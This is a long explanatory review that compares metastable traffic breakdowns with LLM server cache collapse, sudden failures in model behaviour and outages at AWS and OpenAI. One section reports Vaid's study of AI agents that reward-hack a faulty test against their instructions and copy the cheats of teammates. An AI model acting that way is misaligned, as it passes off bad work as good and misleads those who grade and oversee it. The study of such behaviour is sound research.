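| Budgeter, with suspension | 7 of 7 | Less than 5 | 100% |

A run counts as recovered once its hit ratio stays at 0.8 or higher. The last column covers sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after control began.

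The entry limit made new sessions wait while 16 others were active, but it did not restrict sessions already admitted. In the seven arrival sequences that collapsed under every version, 29 to 48 sessions were already open, with 421 to 831 calls still to make. A collapsed server completes about 0.4 calls a second, so those calls alone would take roughly 18 to 35 minutes. The entry limit rescued one of the seven servers, while the fixed session limit and the budgeter each rescued all seven. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

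The latency-driven limit gradually raised the number of active sessions it allowed, and halved that number whenever the median call took more than 15 seconds. It also suspended sessions above the limit, which probably explains why it did better than controlling entry alone. But it started at 32 sessions, far more than the cache could hold, and had to find a workable number by trial and error.

### How the budgeter works

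Huang and Liu's budgeter calculates the limit directly from the cache size. It runs in a gateway, a program between the agents and the server, and keeps a running total of the tokens that admitted sessions need, counting each session's current context plus the longest reply it may receive. The gateway then follows three steps.

1. When a session is about to make its next call, the gateway updates that session's share of the total.
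2. If the total exceeds 95% of the cache, the gateway suspends this session and puts it at the back of a queue. Otherwise the call goes ahead.
3. Whenever a call or a session finishes, the gateway readmits sessions from the front of the queue, as long as the total stays within 75% of the cache. Suspended sessions go before new ones.

The gateway never interrupts a call in progress. The server can discard a suspended session's context, so the session's first call after it resumes usually misses the cache. Calls from the sessions still running start to hit the cache again, which restores the server's speed.

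With a cache of 400,000 tokens, the gateway suspends sessions above 380,000 and readmits them up to 300,000. An average session needs about 21,900 tokens, so these thresholds amount to about 17 and 14 sessions. Huang and Liu had set their fixed limit to the same two numbers after measuring a healthy server, so it worked just as well in this experiment. Moving the budgeter's thresholds by up to ten percentage points in either direction did not change the outcome.

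Suspension delays some users. Sessions that arrived soon after the budgeter started took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on servers that had never collapsed. When only the entry limit was used, 317 of 349 such sessions were still unfinished when the experiment ended.

The evidence that the budgeter prevents collapse is weaker than the evidence that it reverses one. No run collapsed when the budgeter was active from the start, including five with a two-minute burst and three in which the cache was emptied. But the same burst had trapped only 4 of 10 uncontrolled servers, so five runs in a row would escape by luck about 8% of the time even if the budgeter had no effect. Emptying the cache had trapped only one uncontrolled server in five, so three runs in a row would escape by luck about half the time.

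### When sessions grow longer

A fixed session limit is safe only while sessions stay about the same size. Huang and Liu ran a server on short sessions for 30 minutes and then switched to long ones, without a burst. The long sessions began with about 22,000 tokens each, so 22 of them could not fit in the cache even before they grew.

Limits of 22 and 34 sessions suited the short sessions, but all four runs with these limits collapsed after the switch. Limits of 10 and 14 prevented collapse but held back short sessions that the server could have handled. While sessions were short, the slowest tenth of new sessions waited at least 0.7 to 13 minutes for their first call, depending on the run. The budgeter avoided both problems because it counts tokens. A session limit that adjusted itself to the average session size also worked.

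The difference was larger with Qwen3-32B and sessions modelled on real software agents. A fixed limit chosen at a lighter load restored none of three collapsed servers, while the budgeter restored all three in under five minutes. Suspending sessions can only return a server to its normal capacity, so in a similar test the queue still grew slowly after recovery because sessions were arriving faster than even a healthy server could complete them.

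### BASIN

Lu and colleagues designed BASIN to keep a server out of the trap without suspending sessions at the gateway. It combines four measures.

Each session receives a fixed priority number when it arrives, equal to its arrival time plus its predicted peak context divided by 30 tokens a second. Sessions with lower numbers go first, both at the entrance and in the queues inside the server. A session expected to reach 10,000 tokens can therefore overtake one expected to reach 40,000 only if it arrives no more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) after it. This limit prevents a stream of small sessions from holding up large ones indefinitely.

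BASIN reserves room for the longest context each session is expected to reach, which it predicts from the text of the task and the length of the first prompt. It admits a session only if the predicted peaks of all active sessions fit within a budget. It raises or lowers this budget as the hit ratio changes. The predictions are rough, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.56 with the true peaks in two workloads.

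**Borrowed memory.** GPUs that write replies often have idle memory. BASIN stores old contexts there and gives the memory back when replies need it.

**Shedding.** If sessions keep arriving faster than the server can complete them, and the first one in the queue has waited 15 minutes, BASIN starts rejecting the lowest-priority sessions in the queue.

Lu and colleagues tested a simpler prototype on hardware. It ordered sessions by arrival time alone and counted their current contexts instead of predicted peaks. On four H200 GPUs, with arrivals raised fivefold, the prototype achieved 1.20 to 1.70 times the goodput of Continuum, the strongest competing system. Continuum also serves older sessions first and keeps their contexts in the cache while tools run. With SGLang's extra cache alone, the server was trapped in all four scenarios, and the prototype achieved 2.35 to 3.59 times that server's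 goodput.

On two older GPUs, where writing replies was the bottleneck, the prototype completed 56.7 sessions an hour at an acceptable speed and Continuum completed 55.3. The benefit therefore depends on the cache being the first bottleneck. Lu and colleagues adapted the competing systems to SGLang themselves and appear to have run each system once per scenario.

The complete version, with predicted peaks, was tested only in simulation, where it achieved 1.20 to 2.05 times the goodput of the best competitor in six surge scenarios. In a check with longer conversations, simulated goodput was within 11% of the measured value for BASIN and Continuum, but 2.6 times too high for one competitor.

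### Why more cache does not remove the trap

A larger cache lets more sessions run before the hit ratio falls. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a server with only the GPU's own cache could survive a doubling of arrivals at loads of up to 9 sessions a minute. Adding a cache in main memory 40 times that size raised the limit to 19.5 sessions a minute.

A collapsed server speeds up much less, because it finds almost nothing in its cache and so gains little from a larger one. In Lu and colleagues' recovery simulations, extra cache raised the overload rate by 4.5 sessions a minute but raised the rate at which trapped servers completed sessions by less than one a minute. The larger cache therefore widened the range of loads at which a surge could trap the server. On Kerner and Klenov's simulated roads, stronger overacceleration likewise raised the maximum capacity far more than the minimum.

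The trap disappears only if something else, usually the memory for writing replies, becomes the first limit. Until then, operators who use the extra capacity to run at a higher load may be no safer than before. The failure can also be worse. On one simulated server with extra cache, users waited a median of 335 seconds for the first piece of a reply, more than three times as long as on a server without the extra cache.

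### Suspending sessions and holding back cars

An operator can suspend a session, which gives up its place in the cache and can resume later. A road authority can't do this with cars, which take up road space until they have driven out. An operator can also end sessions, as Lu and colleagues did with those left over from a burst. Suspension comes from computing rather than traffic research. Peter Denning proposed in 1968 that a computer with too many programs for its memory should deactivate some until the rest fit, and Huang and Liu describe their budgeter as an application of his idea.

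Entry control works better on roads than on servers, partly because vehicles leave a bottleneck quickly. In Kerner and Klenov's example, a driver crosses the congested zone at the ramp in about 78 seconds. Real queues usually discharge nearly as many vehicles as free flow carried, so the zone can empty within minutes if fewer vehicles enter. A session on a collapsed server may still have dozens of calls left, each much slower than usual.

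BASIN can rescue a trapped server in simulation without suspending any admitted session, but its priority order inside the server has much the same effect, because it makes low-priority sessions wait between calls. When Lu and colleagues removed BASIN's measures one at a time, removing the limit on entry did not lower goodput during recovery, but removing the priority order cut it to 36% of its former level. Valse and Jannesari likewise had to change the order of calls before their trapped servers recovered.

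Entry control can help after a restart. Huang and Liu recommend admitting sessions gradually while the cache refills, the way a ramp meter spaces out merging cars.

### The cost of staying below the metastable range

The surest way to prevent a lasting breakdown is to keep the load so low that no disturbance can cause one. *Failure of classical traffic and transportation theory* (2016) applies a version of this idea to road networks by maximizing total flow while keeping the probability of breakdown at zero. The table compares the lower and upper ends of the metastable range in four examples.

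| System | Lower end | Upper end | Capacity given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerner's two routes | 5,520 vehicles an hour | 6,500 vehicles an hour | 15% |
| Kerner and Klenov's on-ramp | 2,066 vehicles an hour | 2,883 vehicles an hour | 28% |
| Huang and Liu's server | 0.010–0.014 sessions a second | About 0.05 sessions a second | 72–80% |
| Lu and colleagues' simulated server without extra cache | 2.4–3.7 sessions a minute | 12 sessions a minute | 69–80% |

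The first row follows from Kerner's finding that neither merge broke down spontaneously below 3,760 vehicles an hour, a total that includes the 1,000 from its ramp. A jam arriving from elsewhere might still cause a breakdown at a slightly lower flow.

Giving up 15% of a road's capacity at peak times might be worthwhile if it prevents long delays and the excess traffic can travel at another time. The same policy on a server would require roughly three to five times as much hardware for the same work.

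An operator could instead guard only against likely surges. Lu and colleagues' simulated servers survived a doubling of load when they started at half the overload rate. The surges in Alibaba's records were much smaller, so running at that rate would probably be enough for surges like those. It would still leave half the capacity unused, and slow tools or a restart could trap the server even without a surge.

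Active control gives up much less throughput. On a healthy server, the budgeter had no measurable effect on throughput. In 15 simulated scenarios without a collapse, BASIN kept at least 99.6% of the goodput of the best competing system, partly because it stays inactive until the cache comes under pressure. Under steady load, an always-on version had 8% to 30% lower goodput than normal BASIN because it held back sessions that the server had room for.

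## Sudden failures in a model's own behaviour

A collapsed server's prefix cache and open sessions preserve its history, but a language model retains nothing between calls, so a bad call affects the next only if text passes from one to the other. A single call also has no queue where work could pile up.

Anything that persists in a model's behaviour therefore does so as text, such as the conversation so far, an agent's notes or a record that several agents share. This text makes a feedback loop possible, because a model's output becomes part of its next input. An easy way to break the loop is to clear the context, which can erase the history that sustains it.

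Four lines of research from 2025 and 2026 describe sudden failures of this kind. None was designed to run the five tests for a breakdown like Kerner's, but their results are relevant to some of the tests.

### A tipping point in attention

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, derive a formula for when a model's output turns from good to bad partway through a response. They start from a simplified version of a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier text when a model chooses its next token. The head represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The simplified head chooses a token in three steps.

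1. The head computes the dot product of the latest token with every token so far, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. Better matches get more weight.
2. It uses these weights to average the vectors of all the tokens. The result is the context vector.
3. It writes whichever token has the largest dot product with the context vector.

Let G stand for good content and B for bad content. After a harmless prompt, G scores higher, so the head writes G, and each new G pulls the context vector further towards G. This is safe as long as each G raises G's score more than B's. But B's score can rise faster if B's vector is longer than G's and points in nearly the same direction. After enough good tokens, B's score then passes G's and the head writes B.

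Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give a version for whole models. In the same letters, the number of good tokens before the first bad one is

n* = Σ (P·G − P·B) exp(P·G/T) / [(G·B − G·G) exp(G·G/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The sum runs over every token P that was in the context before the good run began, and T sets how strongly attention concentrates on the best matches. The top of the fraction is the lead that the earlier text gives to G, and the bottom is the amount of that lead that each good token uses up. If the top is negative, the output is bad from the start. If the bottom is negative, good tokens strengthen the lead instead of using it up.

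*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example based on *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case in which lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. The prompt is F Q Q F, where F is a neutral fact and Q is an unsettled legal question. G is sound legal reasoning, and B is a fabricated citation, with the vector (0.9, 0.5). T is 1.

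| Token | Vector | exp(P·G) | P·G − P·B | Effect on G's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (0.4, −0.3) | 1.377 | 0.11 | +0.151 |
| Q | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.852 | 0.12 | +0.102 |
| G | (0.8, 0) | 1.896 | −0.08 | −0.152 |

The head first repeats two facts, which makes the context F Q Q F F F, and then starts legal reasoning. The four F tokens and two Q tokens give G a lead of 0.81. Each G token reduces that lead by 0.152, so it runs out after n* = 0.81/0.152 = 5.3 tokens, and the head outputs six good tokens before the first fabrication. After those six tokens, B scores 0.477 and G scores 0.472. Each bad token then makes another more likely, so the output stays bad.

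Restrepo and colleagues say the unsettled question pulls the head towards fabrication, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers, in which each Q token adds to G's lead. Without the two Q tokens, the same four facts would support four good tokens instead of six.

The breakdown in this example comes from steady drift and needs no outside disturbance. The prompt and the training fix the tipping step before the response begins. In Kerner's theory, metastable free flow can last indefinitely if nothing large enough disturbs it. The good output, which Johnson and Huo called a "metastable attractor" in 2025, instead ends at the fixed step, more like traffic on a road where demand rises steadily past the maximum capacity. The example also has no disturbance small enough to die out, because a single bad token inserted anywhere in the good output ends it.

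Steady drift should be easier to foresee than a chance event. Over the first five good tokens, the gap between the scores of G and B shrinks from 0.072 to 0.046, 0.028, 0.014 and 0.003. Johnson and Huo propose a monitor that would track the competition between G and B while the model generates text. Similar drift might explain why some of the probes tested with PREWARN raised an alarm before a loop began.

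The same equations also have a metastable case, which occurs if B is (0.7, 0.5) instead. G then matches G better than B does, and B matches B better than G does, so a run of either can sustain itself. If the sequence starts with one F and the head then writes ten G tokens, it returns to G after four bad tokens are inserted by hand, but keeps writing B after five. If the good run is only five tokens long, three bad tokens are enough to keep the head writing B. This version therefore has a critical disturbance, which grows as the good run gets longer. Johnson and Huo note that good output can become stable under this condition, but their tests concern the case with drift.

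Those tests used six small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Johnson and Huo treated each model as one effective attention head and represented good and bad content each by the average vector of six phrases. They excluded two borderline cases from the 18 combinations of model and prompt that were not controls. In 15 of the other 16, they correctly predicted whether bad content would appear at once or only later.

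This is weaker support than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted immediate failure would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. At most five cases therefore provide evidence about how long a good run lasts. The method also lets the model write one token before making its prediction, which helps it recognize a response that is bad from the start. In two cases, both involving negation (as in "The Earth is not flat"), the vectors indicated bad content although every sentence was correct.

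*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) later extended the comparison to larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and reported good agreement without fitting any numbers to individual models. In October 2026 the Russian newspaper article *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (Российская газета, 2026) reported tests on seven models from three companies. The formula was right for 18 of 19 switches to bad output, a score that does not account for false alarms.

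For a large commercial model, Johnson and Huo relied on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies. They argue that the pattern of failures fits their theory, but they could not calculate a tipping point and check it because they had no access to the model's internal vectors.

### Agents that lose track of the world

Johnson and Huo's theory concerns a single stretch of text. An agent that acts over many steps can also fail because its picture of the world no longer matches the facts. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied this with simulated puzzles in which they knew the true state at every step. In the main puzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. After each action, it updates a written description of where everything is, and Song and Cai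 compared this description with the true state.

Song and Cai varied state size, which is the number of rooms, containers and items the agent has to track, and state dependency, which is the number of conditions that link each part of the task to the current state. They used sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. They ran the puzzle 100 times for each of the 16 combinations, with a limit of 40 steps.

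Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at size 20 or 40. At size 10, its success rate fell as dependency rose. A finer scan at the lowest dependency put the boundary at a size of about 14.

Song and Cai then asked whether the agent's description or its actions failed first. They looked at collapsed runs near the boundary and counted the description as failed once its average accuracy over a few steps dropped below half. Across three puzzles and two models, the description failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs. The median lead was two steps. Both failed at the same step in most of the remaining runs, and the action failed first in at most 3%.

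For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the main puzzle, the average accuracy of the description fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action. An operator could use this decline as a warning only by checking the description against the actual state of the environment, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere.

The sharp boundary does not show that an agent has two lasting states at the same size. Small changes in reliability at each step have large effects over a long task, so accumulated small errors could also produce a sharp decline, although Song and Cai argue that such a decline would be gradual. If an agent must get 40 steps right in a row, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of success changes as follows.

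| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 40 steps right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 90% | 1% |

A smooth decline in reliability per step could therefore appear as a sudden drop in the success rate for the whole task. The choice of puzzle also made a sudden drop more likely, since Song and Cai selected the main one after a pilot study partly because success fell by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency.

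A feedback loop is still plausible. The agent writes each description partly from the previous one, so a mistake can carry over and lead to more mistakes, although new observations can also correct it. To find out which effect is stronger, Song and Cai would have had to introduce errors of different sizes and see which ones the agent corrected. They also did not change the state size during a run, so they could not see whether an agent recovers when the puzzle becomes easier again. They say they are not claiming a phase transition in the strict physical sense.

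Song and Cai tested older models, from 2024 and 2025. Besides Claude Haiku 4.5, they located the boundary for GPT-4o-mini (at a size of 18.9), GPT-4o (15.6) and Llama-3 70B (9.8). They write that stronger models reach the boundary at larger sizes, but GPT-4o failed at a smaller size than the generally weaker GPT-4o-mini. The results are therefore a poor guide to where current models would fail.

### Conversations that do not recover

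Song and Cai's agents had to keep up with a changing world, but a model can also go wrong in ordinary conversation when the facts stay the same and the user reveals them one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into pieces. In one task, the user first asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

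Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When a model received all the pieces of its instructions as a list in one message, it scored about 95% as well as with the original instructions. When the pieces arrived one by one, scores were 39% lower on average.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best attempts at a task fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The same model could therefore do well or badly with the same information. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to early guessing, in which a model fills in details the user has not yet given, proposes a complete solution, and then relies on it even after new information has shown it to be wrong.

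They also tried to rescue conversations by having the user repeat everything in one last message. The table compares this with sending the same list at the start of a new conversation. Scores are averages over four of the six kinds of task.

| Model | Pieces one by one | Pieces one by one, then all repeated | All pieces in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
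| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

In the last two columns, the model's latest message contains the same information, but in only one of them does it follow a muddled conversation. With that history, GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. This is some evidence for a degraded state that outlasts its cause, although the model gets only one attempt after the repetition. Several more attempts would show whether it gradually recovers.

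In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces harmed reliability about as much as splitting it into eight. Under Kerner's theory, breakdowns should become more frequent as load rises, so the number of pieces does not behave like the load on a server.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the experiment on these models and found a drop of 33%. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found that GPT-5's score in medical dialogues fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Those dialogues are based on questions from real patients, so the follow-up questions may also have been harder.

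*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when information arrived in pieces, with losses ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. To test whether the models' own earlier replies caused the loss, Li and colleagues replayed about 3,000 conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again.

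On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures, so the overall success rate rose only from 69% to 75%. Some of the failed conversations that became successes might have succeeded on a second try without any change. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

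Removing the replies also shortens the conversation, which could help by itself. Li and colleagues checked this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original. The average gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version, so the replies' content mattered more than their length.

Removing a model's history raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required software tools, but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored an average of 15 points lower without its earlier replies. Clearing the context can destroy a good state as well as a bad one, because a model that has started well needs its earlier work.

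Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and in 100 of those, replacements at more than one point did. A single wrong turn is therefore often too simple an explanation for the failure.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer another explanation, that the model misunderstands what the user wants. Incomplete instructions might then lead to a poor answer without any trap. The replays suggest that misunderstanding does not fully explain the failures, because many results changed when the model's own replies were removed and the user's messages stayed the same.

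### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad reply can also affect other models that read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating passes from one AI agent to another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

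Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. When live teammates shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
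|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

The spread of cheating resembles an induced breakdown, in which a jam from elsewhere reaches a bottleneck that could have stayed in free flow. An agent that would probably have been honest starts to cheat after a teammate's cheat reaches it, although its task is unchanged. Cheating can also begin without a cheat to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams without it, 4 of 68 did.

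Vaid's results differ from a metastable breakdown in how agents respond to disturbances of different sizes. One accepted cheat was nearly always enough to make GPT-5.6 Luna cheat, so there was no smaller number it might have resisted. Weaker versions of the disturbance had weaker effects. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so if a note said an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat then cheated themselves. This looks more like a graded response than a threshold, although a group of agents could have a threshold even if individual agents do not.

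To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each shown the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating by the last round. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether cheating spreads also depends strongly on the task.

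An ordinary epidemic could explain the growth in cheating on the first problem. If each cheater leads more than one other agent to cheat, a single cheater can start a wave. If each leads fewer than one, the cheating dies out however many cheaters there are at first. For the network to be metastable, the outcome would have to depend on the starting number, with a few cheaters dying out but a larger group taking over the same network. Vaid always planted one cheater, and so did not test this.

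The planted cheater also never stopped cheating. On the A5 in March 2001, congestion stayed at the ramp after the jam had moved on. To look for a comparable effect in a network, Vaid would have had to remove the planted cheater and its submissions, then check whether the others kept cheating.

A smaller experiment came closer to this. Agents solved one problem while shown a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty, then solved a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen the cheat cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. The effect of seeing the cheat therefore persisted after the cheat was removed and carried over to a new task.

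The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. This suggests that the effect depended on the first conversation and that the notes passed on little of it. Cheating could still persist after a change of agent if the cheats stay in shared code or a shared record.

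### The missing experiment

The table shows how the four cases do on the five tests. "Load" means output length for the tipping formula, state size for Song and Cai, and number of pieces for Laban and colleagues. The experiments on cheating did not vary anything that clearly corresponds to load.

| Test | Tipping formula | Losing track of the world | Getting lost in conversation | Spread of cheating |
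|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lasting states at the same load | Fails when there is drift | Untried | Partly passes, but over one reply | Partly passes, but over one later task |
| Small disturbances decay, large ones grow | Fails when there is drift | Untried | Untried | Untried for groups |
| Degraded state outlasts its trigger | Passes in the equations | Untried | Passes while the history remains | Passes in one conversation, mostly not with a fresh agent |
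| Critical disturbance shrinks as load rises | Fails, since one bad token is always enough | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Unprovoked breakdown becomes likelier with load | Fails, since the timing is fixed | Passes, but this is weak evidence | Fails | Untried |

A version of the experiment on agent servers could fill most of the gaps. It would compare matched runs with and without a temporary disturbance, at the same load before and afterwards. Song and Cai's puzzle would suit it well, because a simulator tracks the true state and an experimenter can change the task's size.

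1. Give two copies of an agent the same puzzle at a size they usually handle, such as 8, with the same starting position. Let both work until their descriptions are accurate.
2. Disturb one copy, either by writing false entries into its description or by raising the state size to 20 for ten steps.
3. Remove the disturbance. Restore the original size, and delete any text that the experimenter inserted and that is still in the context. Keep everything the agent wrote itself, because that is where a feedback loop would have to operate.
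4. Give both copies the same sequence of further tasks, and compare them for long enough to tell a slow recovery from a lasting failure.
5. Repeat this with disturbances of different sizes and at several state sizes.

Agents would pass the first three tests if they recovered from a few false entries but not from many, and kept failing long after the entries were removed. The fourth test would require that fewer false entries be needed to cause lasting failure at larger state sizes. The fifth would require that undisturbed agents also fail more often at those sizes, and that their failures last too. If the disturbed copies always returned to normal, even slowly, the sharp boundary that Song and Cai found would be a steep but reversible drop.

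Two copies of a model can also diverge without a disturbance, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The experiment therefore needs pairs in which neither copy is disturbed, to measure how often this happens. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 50% from one of 20%, for example, would take about 36 runs of each kind at every combination of disturbance and state size.

Context length is harder to control. An agent's history grows with every step, so its load may rise even if the puzzle stays the same size, and a disturbed agent may write more than an undisturbed one. Li and colleagues' method of matching lengths with neutral text would help separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of mistakes in it.

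A third group of disturbed agents should start again with an empty context and an accurate description of the puzzle. If they recovered while the others continued to fail, the context would be keeping the agents in the degraded state. If they also failed, the cause would have to be something the reset did not change, such as a file, a shared record or the puzzle itself, which a misplaced object may have made impossible to solve. The same design would work for cheating, with the planted cheater as the disturbance and an empty record as the reset.

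## Outages, attacks and shared faults in deployed AI services

An outage at a real service happens once, so nobody can compare it with a matching run without the trigger. The operator's account can still show whether the problem continued after its trigger was gone and what ended it. Of three prominent outages in 2024 and 2025, only the one at Amazon's cloud business clearly includes a metastable failure, and the software that failed there was not an AI system.

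### Metastable failures in public outage reports

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organizations. The list includes at least 4 of the 15 major outages that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had in a decade.

Engineering errors, such as faulty settings or undetected bugs, set off about 45% of the failures, and surges in load contributed to about 35%. In more than half of the failures, the feedback loop consisted of retries, in which software resends unanswered requests. Operators usually had to turn work away to recover, and the longest failure lasted more than three days.

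These shares are rough because public reports often omit the details needed to identify a feedback loop, and Huang and colleagues mark several cases as only plausible. They also treated load shedding (turning work away) as one sign of a metastable failure, so their sample may overstate how often it is used as the cure. None of the 22 failures involved a service built on language models.

In the best-documented case, Twitter engineers raised the load on a core service to test it. The service had to hold more unfinished jobs in memory, so it spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed the jobs down and left even more of them unfinished. The engineers later cut the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer than at that earlier point, and the success rate kept falling. The service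 recovered only after a restart. It had failed at a lower load than one it had handled earlier, which is good evidence that it had two lasting states, one healthy and one failing.

Huang and colleagues also reproduced such failures in the laboratory. In one experiment, a database received 6,200 requests a second, and its users' software resent a request up to four times if it went unanswered for three seconds. The researchers then briefly cut the main server's processing power.

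| Cut in processing power | Length of the cut | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed degraded |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that stayed degraded, retries pushed the total to about 20,000 requests a second, and the database completed only about 600. In the last two rows, the same disturbance was too large to recover from at one load but harmless at a lower one, which is expected if the critical disturbance shrinks as the load rises. But the table appears to show single runs, and two runs this close to a threshold could differ by chance.

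### The AWS outage of October 2025

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a timing error. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and automated software keeps its network addresses up to date. One copy of that software ran unusually slowly and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, leaving no addresses. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, no system could open a new connection through DynamoDB's public address in Northern Virginia.

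Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but customers still could not start new virtual machines. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, which it keeps active through regular checks. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Once DynamoDB was back, the program tried to re-establish so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse", with no progress in recovering leases.

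At 4:14 AM, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM, the program held all the leases again.

This part of the outage was a metastable failure, which *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, defines as a self-sustaining congestive collapse. AWS does not call it metastable, though several of the paper's authors work there. The collapse continued for almost two hours after the database had recovered, until engineers intervened. The number of servers cannot explain it, because the same program had managed them all before the outage and did so again afterwards.

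The later stages, by contrast, were ordinary overload. Network settings for new machines had piled up in the meantime, and clearing them took until 10:36 AM. AWS says engineers reduced the load while they worked through the backlog.

A feedback loop also formed in the load balancers, which distribute requests among machines. Their health checks alternately rejected and accepted new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. This extra activity overloaded the checking system, and an automatic safeguard began to take healthy machines out of service. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 AM by switching off the safeguard. Late network settings were still causing failed checks then, so AWS's account does not show that the loop could have sustained itself.

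### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* attributes the outage to new monitoring software. OpenAI runs its models on clusters, large groups of computers each managed by a few control servers. The new software made every computer in a cluster send requests to the control servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster.

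The total load on the control servers grew roughly with the square of the cluster's size, so a cluster with ten times as many computers would produce about a hundred times the load. A trial on a test cluster therefore did not reveal the problem. In the large clusters, the control servers became overloaded, and OpenAI's services could no longer look up one another's addresses.

Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 PM, just as customers began to notice, but the first cluster did not recover until 4:36 PM. To remove the monitoring software, they needed access to the control servers that it had overloaded. They made clusters smaller, blocked some requests and added control servers until they regained access.

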